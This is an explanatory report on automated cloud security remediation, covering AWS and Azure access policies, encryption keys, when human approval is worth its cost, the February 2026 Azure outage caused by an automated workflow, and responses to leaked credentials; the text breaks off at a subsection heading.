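# Automatic changes to cloud access rights and encryption settings, and when they need human review

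## How cloud access and encryption settings are changed automatically

Companies that keep data in a public cloud rent storage and computing from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The provider runs the machines, while the company uses settings to choose who can access the data and whose key encrypts it. A large company has thousands of these settings, and one wrong setting can expose a customer database to the internet or stop a payroll run.

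*Remediation* is a change that corrects a security weakness, such as removing a permission or turning on encryption. An engineer can make the change by hand. In *automatic remediation*, software makes it without a person approving each change. Software works faster than a team with a long queue of alerts, but it can also remove access that somebody needs.

### How an access policy decides a request

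An *access policy* is a set of written rules defining which identities may do what to which cloud resources, and under which conditions. An identity may be a person or a program, but it is often a *role*, a named set of permissions that people or programs take on for a task.

Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, set out the AWS version formally. A request has four parts: the identity making it, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the time or the network address. Each statement in a policy carries an effect, either Allow or Deny, and lists the identities, actions and resources it covers, sometimes with extra conditions. AWS grants a request *r* if and only if

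(at least one Allow statement matches *r*) and (no Deny statement matches *r*).

A request is therefore denied implicitly, by default, if no statement matches it, and explicitly if a Deny statement matches it. No Allow statement can override an explicit denial. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives an example policy for IAM, the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. One statement allows every IAM action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and the other denies every action whose name ends in "Report". Under this policy, a request to list users succeeds, but a request to create a policy fails because no statement matches it. A request for the organization's access report also fails, because the action's name begins with "Get" but ends in "Report", so the Deny statement applies. Attaching a second policy that allows reports would not change this.

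In practice, several policies apply to one request, some belonging to the identity, some to the resource, and some to the whole organization. The enforcement code first checks all of them for a Deny and rejects the request if it finds one (AWS, 2025). Software that removes an Allow statement therefore cuts off access only if no other policy grants the same access, while adding a Deny statement always cuts it off. A new Allow won't restore access until someone finds and removes the Deny.

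Most automatic changes to access rights are meant to enforce *least privilege*, the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires. Few organizations follow it from the start. Hall and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which administrators grant very broad permissions so that nothing breaks, then try to narrow them. If the permissions stay broad, an attacker who takes over the identity also gains the ones it doesn't need.

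### Encryption and the second permission

Encryption at rest means storing data in a form that nobody can read without a key. S3, the AWS storage service, keeps files ("objects") in containers ("buckets"). AWS has encrypted every new object in S3 by default since January 5, 2023. Customers who want more control can use a key held in AWS Key Management Service (KMS).

To encrypt a file, S3 requests a data key from KMS, which returns a readable copy and a copy encrypted under the KMS key. S3 encrypts the file with the readable copy rather than with the KMS key itself, then wipes the readable copy from memory and stores the encrypted copy next to the file. When someone wants to read the file, S3 sends the encrypted copy to KMS, which decrypts it so that S3 can decrypt the file. The reader needs permission to decrypt with the KMS key as well as permission to fetch the file.

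Who controls that permission depends on the type of key, and AWS distinguishes three.

| Type of key | Who sets the key's access policy | Can the customer see logs of its use? | Who controls deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer managed | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| AWS managed (an older type) | The AWS service; the customer can view the policy | Yes | AWS |
| AWS owned | The AWS service; the customer cannot view the policy | No | AWS |

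AWS notes that an ordinary access policy allowing use of a customer managed key has no effect unless the key's own policy permits access. Some companies deliberately rely on this. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a setup in which one team manages the bucket and another manages the key. If the bucket team mistakenly grants access to the wrong people, those people still cannot read the bucket's contents, because the key team never gave them the right to decrypt.

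The second lock can also shut out legitimate readers. AWS warns about buckets that collect access logs: if the bucket's default encryption uses a KMS key, S3 may deliver logs that the owner has no means of decrypting. Files encrypted under an AWS managed key cannot pass between accounts at all, so switching a shared bucket to such a key cuts partners off from every new file. On paper both changes strengthen encryption, and a rule that checks only whether encryption is on would approve of them. (Deleting a key is more drastic, since it makes everything under that key unreadable.)

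### One remediation, step by step

Automatic remediation is a loop that detects a weakness, chooses a fix, makes the change, verifies the result and records what happened. AWS offers the parts as separate services. AWS Config checks settings against rules, and Systems Manager Automation carries out *runbooks*, which are scripted procedures. An administrator could combine them into a simple loop as follows.

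The AWS rule *iam-policy-no-statements-with-admin-access* runs whenever a policy changes and checks whether the policy allows all actions on all resources. It covers only policies that the customer created as separate documents, and it doesn't flag a policy that allows every action of one service on every resource.

The administrator chooses the fix once, in advance, by attaching a runbook to the rule and setting it to run manually or automatically. In AWS, the rule can pass the identifier of each noncompliant resource to the runbook, so nobody has to type it in. This example uses a runbook that AWS publishes for detaching a policy.

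The runbook takes the policy's identifier and the role it should run under. Its only step is a script that detaches the policy from every user, group and role that has it. The published steps include no pause for approval and no undo. The *blast radius*, meaning the users and systems that a wrong change would harm, is therefore everyone who relied on that policy. The runbook runs the same way whether that is one forgotten test account or the whole operations team.

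**Verify.** If a resource still breaks the rule after the fix, AWS can retry the fix, for example five times within 300 seconds. In this pairing, the rule examines the policy's text, which doesn't change when the fix detaches the policy. Based on the rule's published description, the policy would still fail the check after a successful run. Even a check that matches its fix tests only whether the weakness is gone, so it wouldn't detect that a team had lost access.

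AWS Config records the state of each run, the times of its steps and any error messages. The provider's general logs add which identity made each call. Together these form an *audit trail*, a record of what changed, when, by which identity and on what grounds. In this case, the only grounds recorded are the name of the rule. Engineers also use the trail for *rollback*, returning a setting to its earlier state after a change proves harmful. To undo the detachment, an engineer needs the list of everyone who held the policy, and after the run that list exists only in the records.

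Automatic remediation can also act on old information. AWS cautions that it works from periodic snapshots, so it can start fixing a resource that somebody has already corrected. Administrators can exempt particular resources from a rule and limit how many fixes run at once and how many errors are tolerated. An AWS walkthrough sets up five automatic fixes with the same limits on each. One turns on version history for storage buckets, which is fairly harmless. Another releases unused network addresses, which the owner may not be able to get back. The error limit does little to prevent such losses because it counts only failed runs, and a run that removes something important without an error counts as a success.

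Many companies also describe their cloud in files that define what should exist. Tools such as Terraform read these files and change the live cloud to match. *Drift* is a difference between the live settings and the files. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed engineers at a large cloud provider about how drift arises. One cause was emergency fixes. Engineers under pressure use quick tools, such as Systems Manager Automation, and never copy the change back into the files, so the next deployment reverts it. An automatic security fix can be reverted in the same way. An ordinary software release restores the dangerous permission, the rule detects it again, and the two systems can keep undoing each other's changes until someone edits the file.

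### Rules, statistics and agents

The loop above follows fixed rules, so a person can predict what it will do by reading the rule and the runbook. It makes errors in cases that the rule's author did not foresee, and it repeats them wherever the same case occurs.

Fixed rules are poor at determining which permissions a person needs, so providers use statistics. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a system that compares the permissions an identity holds with those it used in the last 90 days. A machine-learning model then estimates which of the unused permissions the identity will need later. If people who use permissions A and B usually also use C, the model predicts that a new user of A and B may need C. The model also uses information about which permissions Google bundles into its standard roles and how similar the permissions' names are in meaning. Google Cloud's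 *Role recommendations best practices* says that Google cannot guarantee its recommendations will never break access that somebody needs.

An *agent* is a language model that plans and carries out steps through tools, such as a cloud provider's interface, without a sequence of actions written in advance. Yang and colleagues built an agent called NSync to repair drift. It reads the provider's logs, infers what an engineer was trying to do, and drafts a matching edit to the definition files. On 372 test cases, its first attempt was right about 80% of the time, against 49% for a general-purpose agent. Given three attempts, it produced at least one correct edit in 97% of cases. That figure is relevant if someone can pick the correct edit out of the three. An agent working alone has to use its first edit, and NSync could not test its edits on the live cloud because the researchers judged that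 too dangerous. Other systems, such as CloudFix, use language models to rewrite the access policies themselves.

### From suggestion to unattended change

The way a system detects problems does not determine how much it may change on its own. Google's recommender uses machine learning, but a person must accept or dismiss each suggestion, and the system logs the decision. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer also only reports the unused permissions it finds. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* attributes this to AWS's reluctance to remove permissions from a customer's role and take down a working system. This explanation is plausible, but Sonrai sells a product that removes unused permissions.

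An *approval gate* holds a proposed change until a person accepts or rejects it. AWS provides one as a runbook step. The administrator names up to ten approvers and sets how many of them must agree; the default is one. The request expires after seven days unless the administrator sets another limit, up to 30 days. The step does not work in runbooks that span several accounts or regions, where a faulty change is likely to do the most damage.

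In the most automated setups, the software makes changes and people find out afterwards. Customers can also automate only some changes. For example, Google Cloud suggests that customers who automate its recommendations might apply most of them directly and hold back those that affect many permissions or a particular role.

Two security vendors take different positions on human approval. In a launch statement published by ITOps Times, Sonrai describes WALLy as an AI agent that removes unnecessary privileges and prepares every action for a human to approve. Sonrai's chief executive, Brendan Hannigan, says the hard part of cloud security is fixing risks "without breaking things". Palo Alto Networks' *How Auto-Remediation Shifts the Odds in Cloud Security* (2025) treats human confirmation as a burden of older products. In its central example, the company's software detects that an exposed storage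 bucket and an over-privileged identity together give an attacker a way in, and revokes the excess permissions before a person needs to step in.

The two approaches differ less when both texts are read in full. Palo Alto Networks also sends a change to an approver once its risk crosses a set threshold, and it recommends automation only where confidence in the detection is high and the blast radius is small. It also describes trial runs, health checks and automatic rollback. Both texts are marketing, and neither gives the figures needed to judge which approach does less harm. Palo Alto Networks advertises up to 92% fewer alerts and advises customers to track how often they roll changes back, but it gives no rollback rate of its own. Sonrai gives no figure for how often its reviewers catch a bad proposal.

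### A permission unused for 90 days

Suppose a finance role has permission to read an archive of old invoices. Only one program uses this permission, once a year in the first week of January, to prepare the annual accounts.

AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a service that would flag the finance role's permission as unused. Security Hub checks only the last 90 days of activity, and customers cannot change that window. By early April the window no longer covers the January run, so the permission looks unused until the job runs again, or for about 275 days of the year. Google Cloud acknowledges the same weakness in its own 90-day window, giving rarely scheduled jobs and users on vacation as examples, and it uses its prediction model partly to fill such gaps. The model might preserve the finance role's permission if other customers' roles show a similar pattern,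 but it has little relevant data for a one-off internal program.

If software removes the permission in April without human approval, health checks still pass because no program is trying to read the archive. In January, the job fails because of an implicit denial. An engineer who knows the cause can restore the permission in minutes, but the removal was logged nine months earlier, and the accounts are due.

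The owner can reduce the risk in advance by configuring a separate AWS analyzer. It accepts any look-back from 1 to 365 days and can skip roles that carry a chosen tag, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. A full-year window would nearly always catch the January run, although if the job slips from the 2nd one year to the 5th the next, the earlier run could still fall outside the window for a few days. However, a permission that is no longer needed stays open for up to a year under the long window, and indefinitely under the tag.

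A reviewer may do better by checking AWS's records of when an identity last used each service. AWS keeps these records for at least 400 days, so a check in April can show last January's activity. This works only if the role uses the storage service just for the archive. Otherwise the latest date will be from other use, such as last week's, and the reviewer can't tell when the role last used the archive. The surest method is to ask the finance team.

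### When review pays

Asking takes time, and the weakness stays open meanwhile. A rough test weighs the two sides using five quantities:

- *e*, the chance that the proposed change is wrong
- *c*, the chance that a reviewer notices when it is wrong
- *H*, the harm a wrong change would do
- *A*, the expected loss from leaving the weakness open during review
- *R*, the cost of the reviewer's time

Without review, the expected loss from wrong changes is *e* × *H*. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses get through, so that loss falls to *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, but the company also bears *A* and *R*. Review pays when the saving is larger than the added cost:

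*e* × *c* × *H* > *A* + *R*

In an invented example for the finance role, 2% of such removals are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and each wrong removal costs $50,000 in late accounts and emergency work. The left side, the expected loss that review prevents, is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $500. The review costs $100 and a few days' delay adds $50 of expected loss from an attack, so the right side is $150 and review is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if reviewers caught fewer than 15% of the errors.

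The answer depends heavily on *A*. A permission that has sat unused for three months probably adds little danger by staying another week. But if a bucket of medical records is open to the internet, waiting seven days for an approver could do far more harm than closing it by mistake. *H* shrinks when somebody notices the damage quickly and can roll back the change. In the finance case nobody notices until January, so *H* stays high even though the repair is easy.

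The formula leaves out good changes that a reviewer wrongly rejects. Each wrong rejection leaves a real weakness open long after the review ends, so the expected loss from these rejections belongs on the right-hand side with *A* and *R*. A reviewer who rejects every unfamiliar change could score well on *c* and still leave the company worse off.

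## The Azure outage caused by an automatic access fix, February 2026

Microsoft made a mistake similar to the one in the invented finance example in its own cloud, Azure, on February 2, 2026. A scheduled job removed a permission that looked like a weakness, and customers had trouble creating new machines for almost six and a half hours. When engineers restored the permission, the work that resumed overloaded another service, and full recovery took twelve hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) includes the final review of the incident under the tracking ID FNJ8-VQZ. GitHub (2026), a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, published its own account as an affected customer.

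### A standard fix on the wrong accounts

Azure keeps files in *storage accounts*, which are divided into containers. The owner of a container can allow *anonymous access*, which lets anyone read its files without logging in. Anonymous access is off by default, and Microsoft recommends disabling it for every account that has no specific need for it. When an administrator disables it for a whole account, Azure refuses every anonymous request to that account, whatever the settings of the individual containers. In *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*, Microsoft warns administrators to check how changing the account setting would affect client programs before they change it.

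Microsoft applies the same rule to the storage accounts it manages itself. A workflow periodically disables anonymous access unless an account explicitly requires it. On February 2, the workflow misidentified some of the accounts that were open on purpose. Microsoft attributes the error to "a data synchronization problem in the targeting logic", but does not explain which data were out of sync.

GitHub traces the error to a loss of telemetry, the measurements that systems send about their own state. The two companies' explanations are consistent if the workflow used a data feed to identify exempt accounts and the feed failed or fell behind. An exempt account with no exemption on record would then look like one left open by mistake. This is a reconstruction, since neither company gives that much detail.

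Missing data had caused a similar failure in Azure on July 18, 2024. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Central US Azure Outage* describes how it happened. Azure's storage servers accept disk requests only from machines on an "allow list", which software regenerates regularly. That day the new list lacked the addresses of many legitimate machines. The software published it without detecting the gap, and the storage servers rejected those machines' disk requests. Software that changes access could stop when its data look incomplete, since keeping the existing settings for a few more hours usually does little harm.

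Microsoft's review describes a workflow that carried out a written policy, and does not attribute the February decision to AI. But a language model in the same position would also have needed information about whether a given account was open on purpose. Disabling anonymous access is the standard recommendation, so a model given only the setting and that recommendation would probably have disabled it too. Better reasoning about security doesn't help much if the information about the target is wrong. This applies to any automatic remediation, including software that locks accounts.

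### Why new machines need the files

The affected storage accounts held packages for *virtual machine extensions*. A virtual machine is a rented computer that exists as software on the provider's hardware. An extension is a small application that Azure installs on it to configure, monitor or protect it, for example by adding antivirus protection or encrypting its disks.

After Azure creates and starts a virtual machine for a customer, a helper program on the machine handles the extensions that the order calls for. According to Microsoft's *Virtual machine extensions and features for Linux*, the extension packages come from a repository in Azure Storage. The machine fetches them early in its setup, possibly before it has any credentials, which would explain why Microsoft left the storage accounts open to anonymous readers. The packages are software for general distribution rather than customer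 records, so public access exposes little.

With anonymous access off, the downloads failed, and machines that needed them could not be set up properly. Adding capacity to meet demand also failed, because it requires creating more machines. Azure's Kubernetes service, which runs customers' programs on groups of machines, could not reliably add machines to those groups. The review lists problems with creating, scaling and managing machines, but does not report that machines already running shut down. Microsoft doesn't name the extensions. If they included the antivirus or disk encryption packages, a change meant to improve security also kept security tools off new machines.

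The outage disrupted GitHub severely because GitHub constantly creates temporary machines, called hosted runners, to build and test its customers' code. These were unavailable for 3 hours 45 minutes, from 18:35 to 22:20 UTC, and jobs waited in a queue until they timed out. The outage also affected CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in code. It did not affect customers who hosted their own runners on other providers.

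### Twelve hours

The times below come from Microsoft's final review. The last column gives the time since the workflow started.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 18:03 | The workflow starts and customer impact begins | 0 |
| 18:29 | Monitoring detects rising failures in some regions | 26 min |
| 19:46 | Microsoft links the failures across several regions | 1 h 43 min |
| 19:55 | Failure rates pass the alert thresholds | 1 h 52 min |
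| 20:10 | Teams start work on the cause and a fix | 2 h 7 min |
| 21:15 | A test of the fix succeeds | 3 h 12 min |
| 21:18 | Engineers disable the workflow | 3 h 15 min |
| 21:50 | Engineers begin restoring access widely | 3 h 47 min |
| 00:08 | A second service starts to fail | 6 h 5 min |
| 00:30 | All the storage accounts are open again | 6 h 27 min |
| 06:05 | Full recovery | 12 h 2 min |

The workflow stayed active for 2 hours 49 minutes after monitoring first picked up the failures. Microsoft says engineers disabled it as soon as they identified it, so the delay came from recognizing the problem and tracing it to this job. An engineer investigating failed machine installations has no obvious reason to look at a security job that edits storage settings. An audit trail helps only if engineers can search it by time and affected service, not just by the name of a job they already suspect.

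Microsoft had faced this difficulty six weeks earlier. On December 22, 2025, a configuration change disrupted Privileged Identity Management, the service that gives administrators temporary access to powerful roles. Microsoft says engineers rolled the change back without having linked it to the outage. The company then promised a mechanism, due in January 2026, to help engineers link delayed outages to earlier configuration changes. Microsoft does not say whether the mechanism was in use on February 2.

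In its preliminary review of the February incident, Microsoft put the start of customer impact at 19:46, but later corrected it to 18:03. The correction raises the time monitoring took to detect the problem from 9 minutes to 26, and the time engineers took to stop the workflow from 1 hour 32 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes. The total duration rises from 10 hours 19 minutes to just over 12 hours. *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (Singal, 2026) used the earlier figures, the only ones available that week. GitHub's records support the correction, since its runners were down by 18:35 and it dates its own incident report from 19:03, both before 19:46. A company that estimates its response times from preliminary reviews could greatly underestimate them.

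### Why the region-by-region rollout did not contain the error

Azure is divided into regions, each a group of data centers in one part of the world. Microsoft describes a *staged rollout* meant to keep a bad change from reaching all of them. A change to code or settings goes first to "canary" regions set aside for early testing, then to a small pilot group, then to more and more regions. The software waits between stages so that customers who use Azure in different ways have time to run into any fault. It monitors health signals throughout, and in general a change moves on only while no bad signal appears.

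Microsoft says the February policy followed these practices and initially went out region by region. In its final review, the company blames "the health assessment defect" for the rapid spread of the wrong targeting across regions, without explaining what the defect was. In the preliminary review, it had blamed the data synchronization problem itself for the speed.

The health checks may have measured the wrong thing. A storage account that blocks anonymous access is still working as configured, and the failure appears elsewhere, when a new machine tries to download a package. Among its repairs, Microsoft promises to align the workflow more closely with its safe deployment practices and integrate it with service health indicators, which suggests that this integration was incomplete.

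The word "initially" allows for another explanation. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, writes that the telemetry gap caused *existing* security policies to apply to the storage accounts. Perhaps Microsoft introduced the policy in stages while the data on exempt accounts were correct, and the workflow then ran on a schedule. In that case, the staged rollout would have tested the policy's code, but not the list of targets it would produce on February 2. A recurring job can do something new when its data change, even if its code doesn't. Both explanations could be true, and Microsoft's wording doesn't settle the matter.

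Monitoring detected rising failures fairly early, at 18:29, in only some regions. A workflow that waited an hour after its first region, and stopped if machine creation began to fail there, would probably have halted before doing wider damage. Instead the error reached every public region. Fedorov notes that GitHub normally responds to Azure problems by moving traffic to healthy regions, but this time there were none.

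Even when health checks work as intended, a staged rollout can miss a fault if the early stages are too lightly used or too small to reveal it. The December configuration change passed through several stages with no detected errors. It reached a group of systems with a heavier workload late on a Friday, and customers first felt the effects on Monday morning, about 58 hours later. In March 2026, the early stages of an update to the GPT-5.2 model on Azure failed to reveal a fault because, according to Microsoft, they contained too few copies of the model. The update had reached the whole fleet before the company knew customers were affected.

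### How restoring access caused a second failure

The rollback looked simple because engineers only had to turn anonymous access back on. They validated the procedure in a test region and then applied it one region at a time. They finished restoring the packages for several heavily used extensions in the East US region at 00:07, and a different service there began to fail one minute later.

That service handles *managed identities*, which Azure creates and maintains for programs. A program with a managed identity can get a temporary token to access other resources, so nobody has to store a password. Work that the missing packages had delayed for hours resumed all at once, and much of it needed managed identities. The service in East US received more requests than it could handle. Programs automatically retried their failed requests, which added to the load. Azure's routing then sent retries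 to West US, where they overwhelmed the same service.

An invented example shows how quickly retries add up. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second, 1,200 new ones arrive each second, and programs retry a failed request up to three times. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, the total number of attempts per second is

1,200 × (1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³).

The service answers only 1,000 of these, and the load settles at roughly 2,770 attempts a second, where *p* is about 0.64. A 20% overload has become demand of almost three times the service's capacity. If programs resubmit the requests that run out of retries, the load climbs further.

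Microsoft added capacity by 00:50 and more by 02:00, but the backlog and retries overwhelmed it both times. At 03:55 engineers began removing all traffic from the service so they could repair it without load, and from 04:25 they gradually let requests back in. The second failure lasted 5 hours 57 minutes, nearly as long as the first. It was limited to two regions, but besides disrupting the creation of machines there, it could stop programs from obtaining tokens, which may have cut some of them off from their data.

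The rollback had restored access to the packages in the test region, but that region presumably had no queue of work several hours long, so the test could not have revealed the surge. A rollback does not undo what other systems have done in response to the bad setting. If engineers had restored access at 18:35, the queue would have been much shorter and the second failure might not have happened. At midnight they could still have reduced the risk by resuming the waiting work in batches, though that would have prolonged the outage for whoever was in the last batch. In the test of when review is worthwhile, *H*, the harm of a wrong change, has to include the harm done by undoing it.

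Azure had a similar failure on September 30, 2026. Microsoft says a temporary restriction had paused updates to a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to Azure. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period and overwhelmed a control service that an earlier change had already slowed. Customers in more than 30 regions had intermittent trouble for 5 hours 45 minutes.

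### The promised repairs

The final review lists seven repairs, all with due dates in 2026.

| Repair | Due date in preliminary review | Due date in final review |
|---|---|---|
| Contain sudden load and floods of retries | February | February |
| Fix the data synchronization problem and related code defects | February | March |
| Practice and speed up rollback of the workflow | April | April |
| Keep more spare capacity for recovery | April | April |
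| Roll the workflow out more safely and tie it to service health | Not listed | May |
| Make retries less aggressive | June | June |
| Stop failures from spreading between paired regions | July | July |

The fix for the targeting error slipped by a month between the two reviews, and the repair to the rollout appears only in the later one. Four of the seven repairs deal with overload and the spread of failures, the problems behind the second outage. The other three deal with the workflow. None of the seven adds an approval gate.

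It is unclear whether Microsoft completed these repairs. A version of the status page from shortly before April 2, 2026, repeated the list with no repair marked as completed, although the February date had passed. By November all seven dates had passed, and the page included reports on newer outages but no update on these repairs. This is weak evidence that the work is unfinished, because Microsoft may not revise final reviews after publishing them. After the September outage, Microsoft found that the load protection on the gateway control service was inadequate and set a target of June 2027 for improving it. That finding doesn't show whether the earlier repairs were completed, because the February promise concerned the managed identity service.

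### What an approver would have needed to see

If the workflow had paused for approval and shown a summary such as "disable anonymous access on storage accounts that do not require it, all regions", a competent reviewer would have approved it, because it matches Microsoft's own advice. The chance that the reviewer notices an error, *c* in the test of when review is worthwhile, would have been close to zero, so review would have prevented almost no loss, however large the harm.

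This happened with real reviewers at the software company Atlassian in April 2022. Engineers ran a script that was supposed to delete an app from customers' sites, but it contained the identifiers of entire sites. Atlassian says the script's peer reviewers focused on which interface it called and how, and did not cross-check the identifiers. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

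A reviewer who saw only a list of the selected storage accounts might not have known to stop the run. Someone who recognized the accounts holding extension packages could have stopped it, but that depends on who was on duty and how long the list was, and Microsoft does not say how many accounts there were. Microsoft advises customers who introduce a policy to test it on a small set of resources and look for false positives (resources that the policy wrongly flags). But every account on the list broke the rule according to the data the workflow was using, so a reviewer would have needed information from another source to spot a mistake.

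A comparison with the previous run's targets would probably have helped a reviewer most. If exemptions had dropped out of the data, the new targets would have included accounts that the workflow had always left alone. A count of recent anonymous reads would have helped too, since new machines download extension packages all the time. The reviewer would also have wanted to know which services depended on each account and when the exemption data were last updated.

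Some of this evidence could come from a trial run. For policies that modify resources, Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* recommends starting in DoNotEnforce mode. This is a form of *report-only mode*, in which a policy logs the changes it would have made without making them. Customers begin with the least critical region, compare the results with what they expected and check that their applications are healthy before moving on. For a recurring job, one trial at the start isn't enough, because the data can go wrong later. The health checks are also of little use while the policy isn't changing anything. Before a run like the one on February 2, the useful part of a trial would have been its list of new targets.

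Software could do much of this checking before every run. It could block the run if the exemption data were too old, and pause it if the number of new targets jumped. It could also hold back any account with recent anonymous reads, perhaps counting those reads as one factor in a wider risk score, and let the rest go ahead. A person would then review a short list of accounts instead of the whole batch.

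The accounts on that short list would still be hard to judge. Heavy anonymous traffic may mean that thousands of machines depend on an account, or that strangers are downloading files someone exposed by mistake, in which case every hour of waiting makes the leak worse. The reviewer can't tell which from the traffic count alone, so they have to quickly find out what the files are.

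## Automatic lockout after a credential leak

A *credential* is something an identity uses to prove who it is, such as a password, key or token. A thief may use a leaked credential within minutes, so waiting for a reviewer can do great harm. This is the strongest case for letting software cut off access on its own. In April 2025, however, Microsoft's software reported leaks that had not happened, and people at many organizations lost access to their accounts.

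### How quickly attackers use a leaked key

Many programs connect to AWS with an *access key*, a pair of text strings that works until someone disables it. Developers sometimes publish one by accident, often by leaving it in source code. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers left decoy AWS keys in files on an exposed server for five days in May 2026 and recorded when someone first used them. In six cases, the first use came 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor read the file, and in a seventh it came after 37 minutes. Often one machine read the file and a different one used the key, so the thieves had evidently automated the handover. The sample is small, and a first use may only test whether the key works.

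Serious damage can follow almost as fast. AWS describes a campaign, begun in November 2025, in which attackers used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency at customers' expense and had their mining programs running within 10 minutes of first access. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion from the same month in which the attacker gained administrator rights about eight minutes after first access. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) adds that the attacker used language models to explore the account and write code.

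cloudmagazin (2026) calls the eight-minute case an outlier and points out that attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network in 2025. That is weak evidence that defenders have time. The 14 days measure how long intruders stayed before anyone found them, and an intruder who copies the data in the first hour can still be there two weeks later. The fast cases aren't a random sample either, since security companies tend to publish the striking ones.

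A reviewer who relies on activity logs will usually be too late to stop the first use of a leaked credential. According to CyberDesserts, AWS typically delivers its logs 5 to 15 minutes after an event, and someone still has to read the alert. Software that scans for leaked credentials can be much faster. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a test on GitLab, a code-hosting service, in which AWS restricted a published key after 22 seconds and sent an email five seconds later. An earlier attempt had produced no response because GitLab's scanner for secrets is off by default.

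Telling the owners and leaving the repair to them works poorly. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* tracked more than 22,000 working secrets on two code-hosting services. Most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the project or rewrote its history, and none of these steps stops the key from working. For Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), the company retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. (Truffle Security sells software that finds leaked keys.)

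### What Google and AWS block

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent of an access key is a *service account key*. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person, and its keys never expire by default. Liu and Martucci (2024) announced in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* that from June 16, 2024, Google would disable any such key it found in public unless the customer had opted out. They acknowledged that this might disrupt customers' production systems.

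Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* describes the two settings a customer can choose. Under DISABLE_KEY, the default, Google disables the key, notifies the project's owners and security contacts, and records where it found the leak. Under WAIT_FOR_ABUSE, Google sends the same notice but leaves the key working, although it may disable the key if someone uses it in a way that harms Google's platform. Google strongly recommends DISABLE_KEY.

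Access can continue after the key is disabled, because a program exchanges its key for a temporary token and uses the token to reach data. The token lasts up to 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit, and Google Cloud warns that nobody can revoke it. A thief who obtained a token just before the lockout can therefore keep using it. To stop that, the customer has to disable or delete the whole service account, or add a policy that denies it access. Disabling the account immediately cuts off every program that uses it, including programs that never used the leaked key.

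AWS leaves the exposed key working but restricts what it can do. It attaches a ready-made *quarantine policy*, opens a support case, and notifies the customer by email and through its health dashboard. The version of the policy that AWS last edited in March 2026 explicitly denies dozens of actions and leaves the rest unaffected. A quarantined user can't start new machines, create users or keys, change permissions, read or delete files in S3, or schedule the deletion of an encryption key.

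The policy's text only partly supports AWS's claim that this approach protects the account without disrupting production. Programs that use the leaked key to read their files from S3 or to run AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for them, will stop working. Because AWS attaches the policy to a user, it also restricts a second key belonging to that user, even if that key never leaked. The user can't detach the policy or delete the leaked key, so an administrator with a different identity has to do both.

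One part of the policy is meant to avoid such side effects. It blocks the user from directly granting another identity use of an encryption key, but allows the same request when it comes through an AWS service. Services presumably need these grants to keep handling the user's encrypted data.

A quarantine policy can't protect against a leaked *root key*, which carries every permission in the account, because neither customers nor AWS can attach the policy to the root user. Truffle Security found that about one in six of the 64,024 leaked keys it had verified was a root key. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* also reports that Corey Quinn, a specialist in AWS costs, argues the policy leaves far too many damaging actions open. Quinn bases this on his reading of the policy, not on a demonstrated attack. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*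 (Clark, 2024) describes how AWS has added to the policy's list of forbidden actions before, but such a list will tend to lag behind whatever attackers try next.

AWS describes no way to opt out in advance. An administrator can detach the policy afterwards, although its description tells customers not to.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Google and AWS respond to keys that are public, whereas Microsoft's lockouts began with an internal leak that, as far as Microsoft knows, no attacker exploited.

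Entra ID is the Microsoft service that handles logins for companies. When an employee logs in, Entra issues an access token, which gives short-term access to a service such as email. It also issues a *refresh token*, which the employee's software uses to get new access tokens without asking for the password again. Anyone who copies the refresh token can use it the same way. A stolen refresh token can be more dangerous than a stolen password, because the employee has already passed any second login check, such as a code on a phone.

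Entra stores a date for each user and refuses any refresh token issued before it. Changing that date to the present invalidates all the user's older refresh tokens. The user then has to log in again, which is a minor nuisance.

On Friday, April 18, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs, which normally contain only metadata about tokens, held the actual refresh tokens of a small percentage of users. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces a notice from Microsoft support to customers, in which Microsoft says the invalidation "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have been compromised. The company had no indication that anyone had accessed the tokens without authorization.

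The alerts did much more harm than the invalidation. Entra assigns users a risk level, and a customer can set a rule that blocks anyone whose risk is high. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who saw several users go from zero risk to high with no suspicious logins on record. Another reported an error code indicating that such a rule had blocked a user. Microsoft's software had automatically issued the alerts, and customers' rules then locked users out based on those alerts alone.

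Microsoft's notice doesn't give the number of affected accounts. BleepingComputer's first report, which Wancore republished, quotes a company that manages computer systems for others as finding about a third of its accounts locked. A security provider reported more than 20,000 notices overnight about different customers. Both figures come from Reddit posts, and a notice doesn't always mean a lockout, but the problem was clearly widespread.

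#### Two explanations of the cause

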